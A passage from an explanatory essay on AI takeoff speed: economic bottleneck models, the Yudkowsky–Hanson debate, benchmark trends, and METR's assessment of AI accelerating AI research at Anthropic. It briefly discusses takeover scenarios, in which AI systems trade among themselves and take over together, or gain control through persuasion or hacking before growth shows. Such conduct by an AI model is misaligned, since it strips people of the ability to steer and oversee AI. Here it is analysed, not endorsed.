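Y = (½ × 100 + ½)² = 50.5² ≈ 2,550

| Elasticity σ | Output when A is 100 | Output when A is 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
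| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

If every other industry disappeared, so that B was zero, output at an elasticity of 2 would still be a quarter of A, and the technology could keep growing on its own. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would be zero no matter how large A was.

The elasticity depends on what the technology can do. A computer can replace a clerk who adds up columns of figures, but it can't replace the electricity it runs on. A single essential input that the technology can't make is enough to limit its growth.

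### Slow sectors

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why fast progress in one industry may do less and less for the whole economy. His best-known example was live music. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform now as when it was written.

Suppose 100 people work as tailors or barbers, and everyone wants one haircut for every shirt. At first, each worker can make one shirt or give one haircut an hour, so 50 tailors and 50 barbers produce 50 of each. If tailors become nine times as productive, ten of them can make 90 shirts while the other 90 workers give 90 haircuts, so output rises by 80%. If tailors then become another eleven times as productive, one tailor can make 99 shirts while 99 barbers give 99 haircuts. This raises output by only 10%, and no further improvement in tailoring can raise it above 100 of each.

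Barbers' wages must keep up with tailors' wages, or nobody would cut hair. So after the first improvement, a haircut costs as much as nine shirts, and haircuts take 90% of what people spend. Shirt-making, which improved fastest, has become a small part of the economy, and the lack of improvement in haircutting limits overall growth.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper.

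### What current estimates imply

Jones and Tonetti calculated how much output would rise if part of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If that part accounted for a share *s* of spending beforehand, then for σ below 1:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With a spending share of one half and an elasticity of 0.5, this gives the same doubling as before. The table applies it to three cases they discuss.

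| What becomes infinitely productive | Output multiplied by, at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all work, a third of the economy | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The second row is their rough allowance for all the work a person could do from home with a computer. It assumes the people who used to do this work don't take other jobs. If they moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the labour going into those jobs would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by about half instead of a fifth.

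Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate. They cite a survey of earlier research that puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and two recent studies with results between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also replace people with machines within a task. In their model, AI advances by taking over more tasks, while σ stays the same.

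Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, American business productivity would have grown 87% less from then on, even with the same improvements in machines. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", and they mark the paper as preliminary.

They then simulated two futures. In the first, machines keep improving as they have across American business, and growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. In the second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060, but only because the model no longer contains anything to slow their growth.

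Growth explodes only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in either simulation eventually falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. An explosion and a permanent slowdown look the same for decades. In the first simulation, nobody watching growth rates could tell them apart for 75 years.

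Critics mostly accept the mechanism but expect the remaining tasks to be automated sooner. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

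AI research itself may have bottlenecks of the same kind. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers' work can replace computing power. In a model that accounts for the growing size of experiments, the elasticity is close to zero, so a million automated researchers would be held back mostly by a shortage of computing power. The paper's other model is more favourable to an intelligence explosion, and according to the paper, the conclusion depends heavily on which model is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of data and of human labour to the possible limits.

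Greater efficiency may also offer a way around a fixed supply of computers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that if AI systems need less computing power to run, the same hardware can support more automated researchers, which has the same effect as a growing population. The paper finds that making the systems more capable would not sustain exponential growth if their number stayed fixed. Even with more of them, progress eventually slows if the share of research that only humans can do shrinks too slowly.

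Given these estimates, AI confined to software is unlikely to grow far ahead of the rest of the economy. The estimates are much weaker evidence about AI that could also build and run chip factories, power stations and robots, because there is no historical data on an input that can produce all the others.

### A group that needs nobody else

Yudkowsky considered that possibility in *Total Nano Domination* (2008), written during his debate with Hanson. His example was molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that builds objects atom by atom. Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of computer tools, could use better software to write better software, but he had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and he couldn't improve either. A molecular factory, by contrast, could use atoms from its surroundings as ready-made parts and build its own solar cells. Its owners could reinvest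 everything they made, and each improvement would apply to the whole chain of production.

Yudkowsky thought this made a takeover by one group more plausible. Of a hundred groups working on self-copying machines, one might succeed a week before the others, and by one calculation such machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But he said the group would still need weapons or some other means of governing, which would take a lot of design work, and he expected debugging to remain difficult even after manufacturing became easy.

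Machines can also be partly self-copying. A factory might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip. If its owners can buy only 1,000 of those chips a month, they can add at most 1,000 factories a month. The number of factories then grows linearly instead of doubling, no matter how quickly they make everything else. Meanwhile, other countries would have factories that made nearly as many of their own parts. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could develop smoothly, without giving anyone a sudden advantage.

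Yudkowsky worried more about what would follow if manufacturing and research both became part of the same loop. If researchers were software running 10,000 times as fast as people, a lead of 50 minutes would give them about a year of extra working time. If they used it to become 50% faster, they would gain still more time before their rivals caught up. Today a laboratory that improves a battery by 50% may wait years for someone to build a factory, which gives others time to respond. Yudkowsky concluded that races become less stable as competitors depend less on outsiders, even if they all start level. He did not expect this future, because he thought somebody would build a dangerous AI first.

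Hanson had given his main answer years earlier in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), which argued that people who think about the future tend to imagine far too much self-sufficiency, or autarky. Small human tribes once made nearly everything they needed, and he suspects that our minds still treat this as normal. Modern people are rich because they specialise and trade across the world. The gains from specialisation far outweigh the cost of shipping parts between continents, even though such shipping looks wasteful.

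Hanson accepts that self-sufficiency is physically possible, and his argument is about its cost. Colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to make self-sufficient than colonies in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build them. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and those that trade remain far ahead. To take over, one group would need a powerful technology that could advance without progress elsewhere, and Hanson said there had never been one.

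He also thought that nanotechnology offered less than it seemed to. Manufacturing was about 15% of the American economy, and the machines and buildings it used were only about 5%. Control over atoms would make the equipment cheap, but a factory that could make anything without human help would also need advanced AI to plan production, check quality and recover from errors. Even if all manufacturing became infinitely productive, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a gain of about 7% at an elasticity of 0.3 and 18% at 0.5.

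K. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had shown that mature nanotech machines could do many things quickly. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that jet planes can circle the world quickly, but that doesn't mean the first industrial nation could have conquered it. He guessed that full nanotechnology was one to three centuries away. A reader objected that this estimate assumed human minds would do the work.

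Hanson's case is strong against a group that cuts itself off from the rest of the economy, but a group may not need to do that to get ahead of others. When he posted *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"* during the 2008 debate, a reader pointed to companies such as Google, which use other people's inventions while keeping some of their own secret. Such a company benefits from trade and can still pull ahead, as long as its suppliers keep selling to it.

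The gains from specialisation also don't depend on the specialists being human. Yudkowsky remarked in the discussion of *Total Nano Domination* that many AI projects might keep pace with one another, trade among themselves and take over together, with no place for humanity. Hanson would then be right that no small group can outgrow the world economy, but AI as a whole would still have grown apart from the human part of it. For this to happen, AI systems would need to control mines, factories and power supplies as well as software, and people might notice them gaining that control.

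### Farming and industry

The growth rate of the whole economy has changed before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) modeled estimates of world output over the last two million years as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. One of his models adds the modes together. The other, which he prefers, combines them with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula so that each transition can be sharp or gradual.

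| Growth mode | Doubling time, CES model | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| An unnamed mode, from about 1730 | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

Farming became the largest part of the total around 4800 BC in both models. Industry did so in 1903 in the simple sum, but not until 2020 in the CES model. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, so the 6.3-year doubling time describes a mode that was not yet fully dominant.

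He thinks the farming transition was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, and that industry arrived more gradually because it and the older economy helped each other. He calls the two complements, but his figure for that transition converts to about 1.1 in the elasticity used above. This is slightly above 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes, so the old economy delayed the new one's growth but did not limit how far it could go.

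Hanson notes that some part of the economy is often growing much faster than the whole, but such parts almost always slow down when they reach limits set by everything else. In his series, a fast-growing part sped up the entire economy only about twice in two million years, which supports the gradualist view that a booming industry will usually not speed up the whole economy. But he calculated that if a third transition resembled the other two, the economy would eventually double roughly every two weeks. In his illustration, output would grow more in the six years after the change became noticeable than it had in the previous two million years.

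Hanson thinks rapid growth is possible. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about whether it could be confined to one small group. His estimate of its pace rests on very few transitions, and in the abstract of a later version of the paper he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a transition.

The early figures are also poor. The doubling time for hunting depends largely on two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, which alone imply a doubling about every 220,000 years. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces widely used population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an old book. Hanson's series relies on the same line of estimates.

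Garfinkel mainly questioned a rival account, in which the growth rate rose steadily as the economy got larger. He found little evidence for it before the modern period, and thought a single change around the Industrial Revolution fitted the data at least as well. Christiano replied that the same doubts apply equally to a series of separate growth modes. If estimates of the population in AD 1 are wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration after that date may vanish. He also thought that three modes fitted the better data available since 1500 badly, and that a model with so many adjustable numbers should fit well anyway.

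Nobody has shown that a single invention caused either break. Farming depended on many domesticated plants and animals, and farming populations grew for several thousand years before they dominated the total. For industry, Christiano says there are too many competing explanations and none is compelling. Hanson points to scientific journals, whose number doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output took a century to double. He tentatively suggests that the new ingredient was a network of specialists sharing knowledge.

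An Open Philanthropy report gives a more general explanation. For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output allowed a larger population, which supplied more labour and ideas and so raised output again. In the late 19th century, richer families began to have fewer children, and this loop broke. AI that could replace workers might restore it, since a richer economy can build more computers. The precedent would then be evidence for an acceleration, though the earlier loop involved entire societies rather than a single laboratory.

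Christiano imagined an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. When it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. He thought that, with realistic bottlenecks, total output would probably still double over four years before it doubled in one.

### Whether output is the right thing to watch

Kokotajlo thinks this test measures the wrong thing. People who worry about AI want to know when they will lose the ability to steer events, and he argues they could lose it before growth speeds up. An AI system might gain control through persuasion, hacking or military advice without first being useful to most businesses. Growth could also come late, since new technologies such as electric motors can slow it at first while firms reorganise to use them.

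His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output didn't start growing noticeably faster until around 1850. Someone using output growth to judge when other societies were losing control of their future would have been more than a century late.

Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the end partly because slow regulators may keep technologies like self-driving cars off the roads. In his exchange with Christiano, he also gave the example of vaccines. Scientists could already design one in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would barely change when patients received it. But an AI that built its own molecular factories wouldn't need a regulator's approval.

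The CES formula supports part of this argument. At an elasticity of 0.5, raising A from 100 to 10,000 increases output by only 1%. If bottlenecks are as strong as Jones and Tonetti believe, a huge jump in what AI can do might hardly show up in economic statistics. Jones warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI while hastening its dangers. Growth needs nearly every weak link in the economy to improve, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking one, such as by hacking the financial system.

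Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before people lose control. He argues that AI products take much less time to develop than most earlier technologies, so companies could put a useful system to work across the economy in the months or years before a much better one exists. He also expects weaker AI to have changed the world dramatically before the most powerful systems arrive. The European example weakens this view less than it seems to, because the conquests took two centuries and their victims could see ships and soldiers long before anyone could have measured world output.

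This reply is most convincing for software that firms can install in a week, and least convincing for products that need a factory or a regulator's permission. It also works only if developers release their best systems. If developers keep those systems for their own research, they could improve them several times before customers bought anything, and economic output would stay on trend throughout. AI companies' revenue and the share of their research that AI performs could show such a change before output does, though outsiders would have to rely on the companies for the second figure.

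## What measurements of AI progress show

AI's own track record includes smooth trends that lasted for decades, one jump that both sides of the dispute accept, and faster progress since 2024, which AI systems may have partly caused.

### Chess, images and Go

The Swedish Chess Computer Association gives chess programs Elo ratings based on thousands of games played on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the top rating between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years' progress. Part of it came from hardware, because the association moved some programs to faster computers at the same time as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Top ratings also jumped on other lists, where the computers hadn't changed, so faster hardware doesn't explain all of the improvement.

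AlexNet looks abrupt, but the record before it is too short to show how abrupt it was. In the yearly ImageNet image-labeling contest, the best entry's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet's was 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the earlier trend if progress is measured in percentage points, four if it is measured by proportional cuts in the error rate, and six if it is measured by increases in one divided by the error rate. All three figures depend on the single step from 2010 to 2011. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27%, the third measure would have given about 14 years, and AlexNet would have counted as a discontinuity.

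AlphaGo is the case that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over. Christiano first measured it in "stones", a unit of playing strength in Go. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, so it was only slightly ahead of schedule. The bigger jump came with DeepMind's stronger version of 2017. Christiano put that program about 3,200 Elo points above the best of 2012, and the earlier rate at about 200 points a year:

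3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

He subtracted at least two years for the extra computing power the program used while playing, and some more because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength. His final best guess was about ten years, up from five or six at the start of the conversation.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the unit of measurement in hindsight, to make the result seem predictable. He thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was a huge leap. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That answers the hindsight objection, though a forecaster who had used the graph would still have been surprised by 2017.

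Christiano attributes the jump in Go to how little anyone had invested in Go programs before DeepMind, which put far more engineering into one than any earlier project had. Many people had worked on chess programs for decades, and the contrast between the two games fits his theory that investment makes progress smooth. But these are only two games, and DeepMind also used a new method. AI Impacts' 38 trends include chess and image recognition but not Go, so its count of jumps omits the best-known candidate from AI.

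### One jump on a broad index

For newer systems, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several benchmarks, and gives every model one score. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a data site that charts the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

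In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 in June 2024, so the record had been rising by about 3.3 points a year. That September, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It scored 136.6. By AI Impacts' formula:

(136.6 − 130.0) ÷ 3.3 − 0.2 = 1.8 years ahead of trend

The size of the jump is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for o1-mini is 133.0 to 138.0, which would make the jump 0.7 to 2.2 years. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points. If GPT-4's score fell by two points, the jump would shrink to 1.1 years. Epoch used more models to estimate the earlier rate and got about 8 points a year, which would make o1-mini only about seven months early.

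None of these figures comes near AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off, and hardly any model could reach it. Ten years of progress at 3.3 points a year is 33 points, which is more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, ten years of progress is 140 points, nearly six times that distance. A company could therefore release a model that made every rival model obsolete without producing a discontinuity by this standard. AI Impacts designed the cut-off for ships and explosives, which have records going back centuries, while Epoch's index goes back only to December 2021, and Epoch advises caution with any score from before 2023.

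Sempere's alternative is to count the time until competitors catch up, which suits such a new series better. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top score in March 2025, less than seven months after o1-mini came out, even though OpenAI had released a stronger model in between.

A forecaster who extended the old trend of 3.3 points a year from June 2024 would have expected a score of 150 in mid-2030. GPT-5 reached it in August 2025, about five years earlier. Even a forecast of 8 points a year would have been more than a year late. No single model was as much as five years ahead of the old trend. Most of the error built up because progress stayed faster after the reasoning models arrived.

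### A step or a steeper slope

After a sudden improvement, progress can return to its earlier pace or continue at a faster one. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In a separate analysis, it found faster growth in three of four measures of AI capability. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Non-reasoning models have improved by only about 6 points a year.

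The speed-up came at about the time companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. But since September 2024, the frontier has followed a nearly straight line. A gradualist can fairly say that one new method sped up the field and steady progress then resumed, as happened with land speed records after the introduction of jet engines.

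Christiano's prediction that machine learning would become less jumpy looks right so far. The jump in Go equaled about ten years of progress, while the jump from reasoning models equaled one or two. This comparison is weak support because Go is a single game, while the index averages many tests, which smooths out gains in any one of them. A year of progress in 2024 also took far more research than a year of progress in computer Go.

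### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the task length at which it fails half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* gives a time horizon of 41 minutes for o1, the best model at the end of 2024, and 2 hours 53 minutes for the best model METR had tested a year later. At that rate, the time horizon doubles about every six months. Epoch AI finds that growth in time horizons also sped up in 2024, by about 40%.

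The ten-year cut-off makes even less sense for AI time horizons. If horizons double every six months, ten years of progress multiplies them by about a million. A model that improved on o1 by that factor would finish tasks that take a person about 350 years of full-time work.

Most of the tasks are software problems with clear instructions, and succeeding half the time is a low standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 95% gives a horizon of about two minutes. That last figure is extrapolated from two points, but it shows why a model, like Yudkowsky's self-driving car, can impress people for years before anyone lets it work alone.

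METR also has too few long tasks. The upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise. Globaia notes that horizons above 16 hours are less reliable, and METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, was at least 16 hours. If a newer model had made a large jump, METR could not have used this measure to tell how large the jump was.

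### A test built for AI to fail

ARC-AGI-3 looks like much stronger evidence of a jump. It consists of small game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it put the best AI score at 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

That score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, so it is comparable with earlier scores. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Changing the harness added 37 percentage points, more than half as much as six months of progress had.

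A percentage score can also make steady progress look sudden, because it hardly moves while a system fails nearly everything and then climbs quickly through the middle of its range. In such cases, the odds of success are a better measure of progress.

| 2026 | Best score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 1 to 199 |
| July | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| September | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

If the score is treated as a success rate, which is only approximately right, the odds of success rose roughly threefold a month in both intervals. Three points can't establish a trend, but they fit a very fast and fairly even rise at least as well as a single jump.

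Scores on a new benchmark start low by design, because its makers want a test that people can pass and current AI can't. A test that models already pass couldn't measure further progress. Scores often rise quickly after that. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that AI systems solved 4.4% of SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the score rose by 48.9 percentage points in a year. Someone who knew this history in March 2026 had good reason to expect a steep rise on ARC-AGI-3, even without expecting anything unusual from AI in general.

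Astra scored 167 on Epoch's broader index, 17 points more than GPT-5 scored about thirteen months earlier and close to the existing trend. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 therefore seems to be due more to the test than to a general leap in ability.

A steady rise can still have sudden effects. Alexander, explaining Yudkowsky's view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In his example, the rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society. If many jobs depend on working out unfamiliar rules, passing a threshold in that skill could matter a great deal, even if AI improved at it smoothly. An average of existing benchmarks might miss this because it reflects only the skills those benchmarks test.

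### Revenue, adoption and output

Revenue growth is harder to dismiss as an artifact of a test. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers.

This apparent acceleration could occur without any company's growth rate rising. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. Suppose one firm earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd says the question is whether Anthropic can maintain its earlier growth rate once it earns most of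 the revenue.

Other firms are adopting AI much more slowly. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of American firms that said they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. World output is still growing far too slowly to double in four years.

If AI revenue were 0.1% of world output and kept growing eightfold a year, it would reach about 6% in two years and about half in three. Either revenue growth will slow sharply within a few years or AI will become large enough to show up in economic statistics. For now, the data fit both Christiano's forecast and Yudkowsky's.

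### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think the figures that show slow change are more reliable. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to be important but to take decades to transform the economy.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their argument as a cycle in which researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws slowly change to suit them. Each stage teaches developers things they need for the next invention, so the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole cycle. A program that learns chess by playing against itself can skip this cycle, and AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of training. Self-driving cars have taken two decades because their developers have to learn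 from real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think benchmarks exaggerate progress, because the tasks easiest to score are the least like professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which tests memorised law far more than the skills of a practising lawyer. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when used in hospitals.

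Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is mixed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. But most people used AI so little that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer. They conclude that adoption may have been slower than for computers, depending on how one measures it.

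This calibration is more specific than counting jumps, because it identifies what slows a technology down. It also allows for sudden leaps in what AI can do. If hospitals take ten years to change how they work, a model that improves overnight will still transform them gradually.

Second Thoughts expects believers in faster change to reply that AI could adapt to workplaces, whereas earlier technologies forced workplaces to adapt to them. Start-ups and lightly regulated countries might also adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else. Transformer objects instead that AI looks normal mainly because people have grown used to it. The models of 2025 already answered everyday questions well, so most users did not notice further improvement, while tools for programmers advanced quickly out of public view.

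Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI partly because they think people should, but market pressure might lead companies to stop supervising it. Their strongest point, that developers must wait to learn from the outside world, applies least to AI research, because an AI company can try its models on its own work the day it trains them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

People who argue that past technologies are a poor guide to AI most often cite AI that improves AI. This effect has been hard to measure, partly because people judge their own productivity badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. Models have improved a lot since then, but there is still reason to be cautious about self-reported productivity.

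Counting output can also overstate progress. Anthropic merged about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as it had before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains why this doesn't mean eight times as much research. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding becomes eight times faster, a project takes 56% as long, so researchers finish about 1.8 times as many. Even if coding took no time, they would finish only twice as many. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that people are now writing code to test ideas they would have skipped before, most of which are worth less. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his model.

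In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report's conclusion was not adequately supported. The staff survey it relied on was small, and the questions were too coarse. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before research was fully automated. Later estimates of the speed-up in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, were higher but still short of a doubling. The estimate was 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

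The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, they found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), which is about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

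METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On the simplest reading, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR calls the 80% estimate very uncertain and gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up. The scores come from tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.

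Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details might help other developers go faster. In his reply, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell by how much. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

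Epoch's index shows the whole field advancing in a nearly straight line, while METR found that Anthropic had almost doubled its pace. Both results can be right, because Epoch scores publicly available models and METR included models that Anthropic had not released. A single company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the released models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

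Two years of progress in one year could reflect a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old pace and the following year brings only one year of progress. If the pace has doubled, the following year will bring two years of progress, or more if AI keeps increasing its own contribution.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it said its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times and that it was not confident. The economic evidence on scarce inputs is a reason to expect some slowing, though it doesn't indicate when.

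Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't establish whether the true figure is above two.

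Even a runaway acceleration might never register as a discontinuity. Suppose AI makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, then four years' worth the next year and eight the year after. After those three years, it has made 14 years of progress at the old rate and is 11 years ahead of the old trend. But if developers set a new record every month, each record in the third year adds only about eight months of progress at the old rate, so AI Impacts' method would find no jump at any point. People who relied on the calibration argument to rule out a fast takeoff could therefore be badly wrong even if the argument is right about the size of the steps.

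Faster AI research also doesn't determine how soon other technologies follow. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that automated research would make AI much better very quickly, but objects to the claim that the improved AI would then develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years. Hardly anyone has worked out how difficult those would be, even for a very large number of expert AI systems. Epoch proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating the time or resources the AI would need to develop it.

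This kind of reasoning has precedents. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated from the physics of rockets that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch admits that it picked successful examples. Still, Tsiolkovsky did for rockets roughly what Bensinger wanted someone in 1800 to attempt for the superbomb, and he could not have learned which fuel to use from records of earlier vehicles.
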